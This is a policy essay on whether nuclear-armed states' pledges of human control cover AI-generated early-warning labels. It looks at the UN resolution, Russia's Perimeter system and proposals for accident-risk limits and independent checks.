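Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. All seven seem to rule out letting a computer launch missiles on its own. They differ on whether people must also control the information that reaches a leader, such as an AI summary of intelligence reports or a missile warning.

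Suppose a radar picks up a spent rocket stage falling out of orbit. An AI model labels the track "ballistic missile", and the label appears on the duty officers' screens and then in the leader's briefing. Nobody examines the radar data behind it. The leader is free to launch or to wait, but believes the radar has detected a missile.

The table applies that label to each promise. The wording comes from the Arms Control Association, except for India's, which comes from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The Russian text is an unofficial machine translation.

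| Who and when | Operative words | Must a person control the label? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if labelling is "critical to informing" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
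| United States, report to the 2026 treaty conference | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Probably, but one person somewhere in the chain might be enough |
| Russia, report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| China, white paper of November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Only if the warning computer is a "relevant weapons system" |
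| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | No |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Perhaps, because of "meaningful" |

### Promises about "informing and executing"

A warning label for an incoming missile informs a leader's decision whether to launch and is among the most critical inputs to it. The natural reading of the 2022 paper is therefore that a person must control this step, for instance by comparing the label with the radar data and having the authority to reject it.

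But the three governments have not said which actions are critical. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review uses almost identical wording, and Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether that wording covers only what happens immediately around the president or also steps further down the chain. If it covers only what happens immediately around the president, an officer might satisfy it by reading the model's conclusion aloud. Depp and Scharre also ask whether that officer has to understand the data and form her own judgement.

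The wording of the software's output also matters. In one of Depp and Scharre's examples, an algorithm has learned to spot the signs of a missile being fuelled. It could report "fueling", which might prompt an analyst to look for more information, or "preparing to launch", which is already an interpretation of the fuelling. An analyst who passes on the second report is "involved", but she may have contributed nothing to the interpretation.

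The 2026 American report keeps the word "informing" but drops "all actions critical to". This could make the promise stricter, since officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it not critical, or looser, since one human anywhere in the process might now be enough. The drafters may also just have wanted a shorter sentence. Both the 2022 review and the 2026 report also cover decisions to end nuclear use, so the promise should apply to software used to inform the president whether the enemy has stopped firing.

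Britain used a second wording in its June 2022 defence AI strategy, which promises "human political control of our nuclear weapons" regardless of any use of AI in the country's strategic systems. This clearly commits Britain to keeping humans in charge, but it allows an AI-generated label and does not require anyone to check it.

### Promises about the decision, or about carrying it out

The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the leader's decision, which the radar label has already influenced by then. India's October statement has the same limit. In February 2026 its foreign secretary had been somewhat broader and firmer, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Those decisions could include dispersing missiles or putting them on alert, though still not the radar label. Even so, India's two statements supersede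 the finding in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) that Indian officials were reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI, much less make commitments about them.

The principle in section 1638 applies even later, after the president has given the order. A "positive human action" in execution is something like a launch officer turning a key. Requiring that action would stop software from firing the missiles by itself, but the officer would turn the key just as readily if the order was based on a false label.

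In its white paper, China says human control is meant "to prevent unauthorized actions". A launch ordered by a leader who believed the label would be authorised, so this purpose does not help much here. Saalman points out that China called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" in 2021, named nuclear weapons in the 2024 statement with Biden, and then returned to the earlier wording. She takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. She may be right, but the white paper does not contradict the 2024 statement, and a government can use general language in a general document without withdrawing a specific promise.

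Russia's phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough to include a radar station, but Russia could say that people play the "decisive role" as long as its leaders make the final decision. In December 2024 it objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them, though it does not clearly define "decisive role" either.

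Pakistan's wording mentions only decisions about nuclear use, but the word "meaningful" may extend it to the label, since most definitions of meaningful human control require adequate information. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France have endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action", from an international summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the phrase "informing and executing". Saalman notes that China and India have not endorsed it.

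The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. The only known evidence of their positions is their votes at the United Nations, which give little indication of how either country would use AI in its own forces.

### The General Assembly's resolution

In 2025 Mexico and several other states without nuclear weapons proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems themselves. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and confirm that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

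The resolution is broader than most of the national promises because it applies to the systems and not only to the decision. It would probably cover the radar classifier's label, although states disagree about what the systems include. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the American definition of NC3 includes the infrastructure for knowing what is happening and for planning and directing forces, whereas in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. An American official would therefore find it harder than a Chinese one to argue that a radar classifier falls outside the resolution.

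Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's First Committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

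RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, summarises the reasons they gave. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France said the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside these systems and to recognise that nuclear states differ in how they manage the systems and how much they disclose.

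The Western complaint is accurate, because the resolution lists benefits only for disarmament and its verification and does not mention fewer false alarms. But this is a weak reason to vote against a demand that the three governments say they already meet, especially since the preamble quotes the French and British promise about "informing and executing". The governments may have been more worried about the demand to "operationalize" human control, which would have pressed them to specify which actions that control covers.

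A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, which suggests that they objected only to the nuclear text. The United States voted against it, after supporting a similar resolution in 2024. According to Klare, the American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in the First Committee's debate in October 2026, the United States again resisted a UN role, saying that the organisation was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence".

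### Two conferences and Congress

The American and Russian reports of 2026 were national statements to the Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference, which did not turn them into a common commitment. The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Each government can therefore still interpret or replace its own statement without consulting anyone else.

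States without nuclear weapons have gone further. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in early-warning and command-and-control systems and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of them boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

In April 2023, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress instead passed a weaker provision, Section 1638, which states a policy that AI "should not" compromise human action. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no later act of Congress on the subject.

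Congress has used stronger language before. Depp and Scharre recall that during the "Star Wars" programme of the 1980s, Congress required by law an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. A later administration could quietly rewrite a posture review, but it would have needed Congress's approval to drop that requirement. Even the 2023 bill, however, concerned systems that launch weapons, so it would probably not have covered a program that only labels radar tracks.

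### What would the promises say about Perimeter?

Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", is a Soviet system built in the 1980s to ensure retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders. According to Depp and Scharre, senior Russian officials described it as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved". These remarks are good evidence that the system exists and that Russia has maintained it, but they do not explain how it works.

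According to the usual account, which rests on reports, someone first has to activate the system. If its sensors then indicate that a nuclear attack has taken place, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives a relatively junior duty officer the authority to launch. None of this requires modern AI. The officials' remarks do not make clear whether the 2018 improvements changed any of these steps, or whether Russia keeps the system switched on in peacetime.

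If the reports are right, Perimeter could satisfy a promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the duty officer is human. But the officer would know only what the sensors indicated and that headquarters was silent, and the silence might just mean that the communication lines had failed. His control could be very weak by the standard of adequate information and time.

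Russia has promised "strict oversight" by its highest military and political leaders, but Perimeter is designed for use when those leaders can no longer exercise it. Russia could count their earlier decision to activate the system as oversight, though this has the same weakness as launching a drone that later chooses its own target.

The phrase "informing and executing" is harder to reconcile with the system. Sensors and a timer determine that the country has been attacked and its leaders incapacitated, and launch authority then transfers automatically. These are surely critical steps, and no human controls them when they happen. Depp and Scharre think US policy appears to prohibit such a system, but they want the government to say so explicitly.

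If Russia removed the duty officer and let the machine launch the missiles, the system would violate all of these promises on any ordinary reading. But a promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons may permit the system that reportedly exists, in which the officer remains.

A serious argument for Perimeter is that leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch hastily on a warning. The system is also supposed to react to an attack that has already happened, not to a warning of incoming missiles that may come from a failed chip. It could therefore make a launch on a false warning less likely, but it adds another way for nuclear war to start if the sensors and communication links fail together.

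Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Launching a nuclear missile is a decision to strike, but Depp and Scharre point out that a government could in principle send such a drone on patrol and decide later whether to attack. A promise about "the decision to use" does not settle whether a person must be able to communicate with the drone while it is on patrol, which may be difficult under water.

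### Do the pledges matter?

The first reason to think these promises set a norm is the number of states that have made them. Governments that agree on little else have endorsed some form of human control, and the American promise about "informing" survived the change from Biden to Trump. Saalman warned in February 2026 that the American position was hard to determine without a new posture review, but three months later the administration repeated the promise's central words. Depp and Scharre add that official policy sends a signal to the people in the armed forces who design and buy equipment.

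The promises also rule out a proposal by some American analysts that the United States build its own dead-hand system in response to faster weapons and AI. A government that has promised to keep a human in the loop would find such a system harder to justify, even though the promise is not legally enforceable.

RSIS reads the votes against the UN resolution as evidence for the norm, arguing that the nuclear states opposed a non-binding text because they thought it would create expectations about their behaviour. That is plausible, though governments also vote against texts because they consider them badly drafted. RSIS also values the resolution as a way to keep states talking. The Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more reserved, calling the resolution a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

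Sceptics can point out that the promises show hardly any restraint, because no government wants its missiles launched without its permission. A state would show more restraint by promising to give up something it wants, such as a faster warning system that analysts cannot check.

Su and colleagues find that states have not clearly defined which actions must remain under human oversight, and that each understands "human control" differently. One state may require a person to approve a step, while another requires only that a person be able to interrupt it. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to apply or enforce the principle. Saalman notes that Washington's preference for "judgment" over "control" in conventional weapons could blur the rule for aircraft and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear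 warheads.

Verification is even harder. Satellite images can be used to count silos, but not to check whether an analyst looked at the radar data before accepting the label. States have good reasons to keep these systems secret and isolated, including protection against sabotage, and are unlikely to let a rival inspect the software. Even a visit to the warning centre might confirm only that a person was at the screen, as there was at the Patriot batteries in Iraq, and not that the person had meaningful control.

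The sceptics are right that the promises give other countries little assurance about warning and intelligence systems, but the wording can still matter at home. An American officer who thinks a new model leaves analysts too little time to examine a track can cite her government's promise, because it covers how people inform the president. An Indian officer with the same worry could cite his government's promise about the decision, but his superiors could answer that the prime minister would still be making that decision.

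## Proposals for a stricter nuclear standard

A government's pledge of human control gives an officer who doubts a new warning model no standard to judge it by. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put more AI into nuclear command systems. Proposals from think tanks and academics to fill this gap include forbidding certain functions, limiting the risk of an accidental launch, requiring checks that do not depend on AI, and setting rules for testing, training and review time.

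### Functions to forbid

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood and proven. They also wanted states to avoid automated retaliation. Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) later suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an achievable near-term goal, because such weapons are probably not yet in service. They thought the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its nuclear drone conventional.

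Extending a ban from nuclear-armed autonomous systems to all those that could carry nuclear weapons closes a loophole but makes the ban much harder to accept. A navy might promise never to put a nuclear warhead on an undersea drone, but it would be less willing to give up every autonomous drone that could carry one.

A ban on autonomous launch would also leave most of the warning chain untouched, including software that labels radar tracks. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, therefore proposed two tiers of rules. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions, then identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical red lines for each. One might forbid a machine-learning model from raising the alert level by itself. Rules for particular systems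 would also probably outlast limits on a model's technical characteristics, which progress in AI could soon make obsolete.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and others meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). That wording could cover warning software. No government will admit that its own integration is reckless, so negotiators would need a way to distinguish reckless integration from safe integration.

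### A limit on accident risk

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, propose a numerical limit on the risk of an accident. They think human-in-the-loop pledges are insufficient because errors can spread unnoticed through a complex system and operators may trust a machine too much or too little. Pledges also don't keep the risk of an accident below any particular level, and without such a limit, they write, a pledge provides "little more than an illusion of safety".

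In their article, Saltini and Pan give an accidental launch risk of less than 1 in 10,000,000 a year as an example of a measurable objective, but they do not derive the figure. They model it on a benchmark that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set by 1986, under which a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a large radioactive release in each year of operation.

American nuclear power regulators originally prescribed equipment, such as several backup systems, without explicitly considering how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded this work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulators could then require an outcome and let the operator decide how to achieve it. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether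 by a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan want the same flexibility for nuclear command, because states will use AI in different ways and the technology changes quickly.

The main method is an event tree. An analyst starts with something going wrong, such as a model reporting missiles that do not exist. The tree branches at each safeguard. A redundant system may correct the data, or operators may catch the error by checking the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false data reach staff, who prepare strike recommendations. Multiplying the probabilities along the branch where every safeguard fails gives the risk from that starting event. The analyst repeats this for other starting events, such as a cyberattack or a broken chip, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds the limit, the state has to remove some of the AI or improve the safeguards.

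A limit of one in ten million per year is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but it may still be too lenient. If nine nuclear-armed states each just met it, the combined risk of an accidental launch would be about one in 11,000 over a century. If such a launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, the risk permitted to each state would amount to ten expected deaths a year. Saltini and Pan accept that even the lowest achievable risk might be unacceptable.

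They also want states to agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, which is a different test from the limit. Software that cuts a country's risk from one in a million to one in two million passes this test but leaves the country above the limit. Software that raises the risk from one in 100 million to one in 20 million fails the test but stays within the limit. A standard could apply this test to each new piece of software and the limit to the whole system, including its older parts.

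### An illustrative risk chain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a warning system produces 0.1 serious false alerts a year, or one every ten years. Staff endorse 1 per cent of them as real, and a leader who receives an endorsed alert launches in 0.1 per cent of cases. The annual risk of a launch on a false alert is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

An AI model then halves the number of false alerts. But staff come to trust it, because it is usually right, and now endorse 5 per cent of the false alerts that remain:

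0.05 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000025, or 2.5 in a million

The risk is 2.5 times as high even though the system produces half as many false alerts. At that rate of endorsement, the system would have to eliminate 80 per cent of the original false alerts to keep the risk where it was.

| | False alerts a year | Staff endorse | Leader launches | Annual risk, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 |
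| AI, staff as careful as before | 0.05 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| AI removes only the obvious false alerts | 0.05 | 2% | 0.1% | 1 |
| AI, staff more trusting | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| AI, staff and leader more trusting | 0.05 | 5% | 0.2% | 5 |

The third row shows that AI can fail to help even if staff become no more trusting. Suppose that nine in ten of the old false alerts were absurd, like the random 2s of June 1980, and staff never endorsed them. Staff endorsed a tenth of the remaining, convincing ones, or 1 per cent of all false alerts. If the model halves the number of false alerts by removing only absurd ones, staff still endorse exactly as many as before.

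The sensor's accuracy cannot be the standard by itself. A laboratory test measures how accurate the sensor and its software are, but the system's safety also depends on which errors remain and how people react to them. People may check less carefully because the laboratory result was so good.

The third number is the hardest to estimate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would not hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. This is plausible and gives a reason to think the number is small. But if staff have endorsed a machine's false warning, leaders may not see it as a machine's advice.

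An annual average also obscures how much of the risk is concentrated in crises. Suppose the old system spends 5 per cent of the year, about 18 days, in a serious crisis. During those days staff endorse 10 per cent of false alerts, and the leader launches on 5 per cent of the endorsed ones. The crisis days then add 25 in a million to the annual risk, far more than the rest of the year. A standard that required testing only in calm conditions would leave nearly all of the risk unmeasured.

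### Confirmation without AI

A state could also require officers to confirm any serious warning without relying on the model. Saltini (2025) makes a similar proposal in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Leadership Network. She recommends redundant systems alongside the AI, so that the whole still works correctly if the AI fails. Her basic principle is that no AI failure should lead to catastrophe. She would set thresholds for integration based on the technology's characteristics, its role in or near the nuclear command system, and the amount of human control and redundancy around it. An image-recognition model that nobody can explain or check would be very risky in early warning, but the same kind of model could be useful if engineers had largely fixed its faults and a second system backed it up.

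No one can guarantee a literal "never." A more workable standard is that no AI failure should be enough to cause a launch unless something else fails separately.

Redundancy alone may not ensure this, because two models trained on the same data could fail together. A stricter rule would keep machine learning out of at least one route from the sensor to the officer. It could still allow the simpler, rule-based software that militaries have used since the Cold War. Saltini distinguishes this software from newer models because its risks are very different.

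In the example with more trusting staff, a separate check that stopped 90 per cent of endorsed false alerts would cut the risk from 2.5 to 0.25 in a million. That risk would be lower than the old system's but still above Saltini and Pan's example limit. To meet the limit, the check would have to stop 96 per cent of those alerts.

This safeguard is expensive because the state has to maintain older equipment and keep training people to read raw radar and satellite data. The officers also need authority to reject the model's conclusion. If they only glance at the second screen to complete a checklist, the second route provides little additional checking despite the expense.

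### Rules on testing, training and time

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy fellow's memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a common set of tests for American nuclear agencies. Testers would first measure how often a model invents false information when given data like that it would handle in service, even if that data is secret. They would then watch operators use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the system to see how the software and its users respond.

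The memo would put the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command in charge of applying the framework. It would also give the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. Members who know how AI fails could then object to a system before the military buys it, which is much easier than removing it later.

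The tests with tired operators would help to estimate the second number in the risk chain. The memo sets no pass mark, however, so the tests could show that officers accept 5 per cent of false alerts, but not whether that is too many. The two proposals would work better together, because Saltini and Pan set a limit but give few details about how to test people.

Su and colleagues suggest that national regulators hold AI in nuclear systems to higher standards, following the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties where the risk is greater. They also propose a shutdown mechanism. Such a mechanism makes sense for a warning model only if officers can still do the model's work after switching it off, which is another reason to keep a warning process that doesn't use AI.

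Amoroso and colleagues focus on the people who use the software. They want it to slow users down before high-stakes judgements and flag situations in which users are likely to rely on it too much. For instance, a warning screen might hide the model's conclusion until the officer has recorded her own reading of the radar data. Training should teach officers how to operate AI, but also make them sceptical of it and correct exaggerated claims they may have heard. Commanders should make clear who is responsible for design, deployment and use. Amoroso and colleagues would put these rules in a treaty or, if states cannot agree on one, in national doctrine and military manuals.

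In the European Leadership Network commentary on the Rome meeting, Nikita Gryazin argues that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the time and authority to disregard it. He also wants governments to repeat their reviews of nuclear safeguards as the technology changes.

Neither he nor Amoroso and colleagues give a minimum number of minutes for review. A fixed minimum would be hard to keep while a country plans to launch before incoming warheads land, because the missiles' flight time limits the time available. Gryazin recommends de-alerting, which means changing the forces so that they take longer to launch. This reduces the pressure to act on a warning, but a government that fears losing its land-based missiles in a first strike may find it harder to accept than any rule about software.

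The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to turn such ideas into specific policy options. The partners consider the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". They plan to test their policies in tabletop exercises for the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The second step matters because a rule written for a president with sole authority may not suit a state where a council decides.

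### Can anyone validate such small numbers?

Observation alone could confirm an annual risk as low as one in ten million, with 95 per cent confidence, only after about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The world has gone 77 years without an accidental launch since 1949, when a second country acquired nuclear weapons. By the same calculation, that record rules out only an annual risk above about 4 per cent.

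The best reply is to test the parts separately. If staff reject all of 60 realistic false alerts, testers can be about 95 per cent sure that they would endorse fewer than 5 per cent under the same conditions. Showing with the same confidence that the figure is below 1 per cent takes about 300 alerts. A warning centre could run either number over a few years of exercises. But showing that the chance of the leader launching is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 drills, which is more than any president will do.

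A standard could therefore leave out the leader's response and limit how often an endorsed false warning reaches the leader. In the example, that happens once in 1,000 years with the old system and once in 400 years with AI and staff who trust it. These figures are still estimates, but they do not require guessing what a frightened president would do.

The exercises also have a weakness, because officers who know they are in a drill may be more careful or more relaxed than usual. Testers could surprise them by putting false data on the live screens, but this would recreate the danger of November 1979.

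Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that reactor regulators kept some fixed requirements and layers of backup for this reason. They argue that even if states cannot calculate the risk with confidence, trying to do so will show that a pledge of human control is not enough. That is right, but it also means that a government should not remove a safeguard because of a precise figure. An event tree is more reliable for comparing two designs, or finding the weakest step in one, than for proving that a country's risk is below one in ten million.

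### When conventional and nuclear forces share sensors

A satellite that detects the launch of a nuclear missile can also detect a conventional one, and an army will want to process the satellite's data as fast as possible to protect troops. A stricter standard could cover much of the armed forces if it applies to every system that might influence a nuclear decision, but if it applies only to dedicated nuclear systems, many errors will still reach them from systems it does not cover.

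Shanahan wants governments to examine everything that feeds nuclear decisions, including conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and networks. He includes Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret images. That scope is sensible for a review meant to find dangerous connections, but a strict rule that broad would be very burdensome.

The rule could instead apply to how people use the data. An air-defence crew could act on an AI assessment under the ordinary military rules, but a nuclear warning centre that received the same assessment would also need the original sensor data, a label showing that AI was involved, and a separate check. Nuclear and conventional forces could then share a satellite while following some different procedures.

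The boundary would not be perfect. A report that begins as routine conventional intelligence might become important to a nuclear decision two days later, after three offices have summarised it and somebody has dropped the label. Labels would have to stay with the data from the start, even when nobody expects it to inform a nuclear decision.

### Secrecy and verification

A stricter standard would be as hard to verify as the existing pledges. Su and colleagues consider it practically impossible to give inspectors the access they would need, even between cooperating states. Saltini and Pan prefer broad safety goals partly because specific rules about AI are hard to verify. But a rival cannot check a risk estimate either, because a government could announce that it had met the limit and keep the whole calculation secret.

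The objection is strong against a treaty whose value depends on both sides complying, but weaker against a national standard. A country that gives up missiles may be worse off if its rival secretly keeps its own, but reducing the risk of a mistaken launch makes a country safer whatever its rival does.

Outsiders with security clearance can also check compliance within their own country. The Senate and congressional auditors investigated NORAD's false alarms in 1980 and 1981 and published much of what they found. A similar body could examine a warning model before it enters service, as long as that body does not report to the command that wants the model.

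Su and colleagues suggest that states exchange results from safety tests and simulated attacks, and set up hotlines for AI incidents. Governments would need to choose carefully what to share, because a detailed account of how a model fails could also be used to deceive it. Summaries and test methods would be safer to exchange, though less reassuring.

These proposals will not convince every government. Saltini and Pan observe that a state that feels strategically weaker may accept more risk from AI to make decisions faster. Its leaders may fear losing their forces to a first strike more than they fear launching by mistake.

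### Refusing AI also carries risk

In the second row of the table, AI halves the risk because staff remain as careful as before. A country that banned the model to protect people would keep a risk of one in a million instead of reducing it to one in two million.

AI could have benefits outside early warning. Hruby and Miller judged that using AI to make communications more reliable and to support decisions was relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but needed more research. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), also saw ways AI might reduce nuclear risk. Saltini suggests using it in war games, where a model's tendency to invent things can help officers prepare for the unexpected.

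This is a good argument against banning all AI from nuclear systems, but none of the main proposals would do that. A limit on accident risk would also apply to old equipment, so a military could not keep a faulty 1970s computer just because it contained no AI. Developers of a new model would still have to show that the whole system, including its users, became safer.

If the standard limited only accidental launches, a country could meet it by switching off its warning system, so the standard also has to cover missed attacks. How many missed attacks a country can tolerate depends on its forces. A country with submarines safely at sea can wait for better evidence more easily than one that relies on missiles in silos.

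### Would a nuclear rule weaken the rules for other weapons?

If governments reserve strict human control for nuclear weapons, they may find it easier to argue that conventional weapons need less of it. Su and colleagues point out that the United States already does something like this, promising a human in the loop for nuclear decisions while requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons. A diplomat opposing a treaty on drones could say that her country already takes human control seriously where it matters most.

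Officials from states without nuclear weapons also worry that promising human control over nuclear use makes a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. According to Saltini, who cites confidential American government sources, this was reportedly why the United States removed the nuclear pledge from its 2023 declaration on military AI before inviting other states to endorse it. The 2024 "Blueprint for Action", which Saltini also quotes, kept the pledge and addressed this worry with little drawback by adding that the pledge was "without prejudice" to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

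A two-layer rule would address the first worry. All weapons would have to meet the same minimum requirements for information, time, authority and responsibility, and nuclear systems would have to meet further ones. A government could not then cite the nuclear rule as a reason to lower the minimum. However, states would have to agree on that minimum, and so far they have only a non-binding text. There is little reason to wait for a binding one before improving nuclear safeguards, because a government can improve its own warning system without anyone else's consent.

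Weak rules for conventional weapons can also undermine the nuclear standard directly. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. If an autonomous drone misidentified an early-warning radar as an air-defence radar and attacked it, the country that lost the radar might think a nuclear attack was beginning, even if its officers checked their screens carefully.
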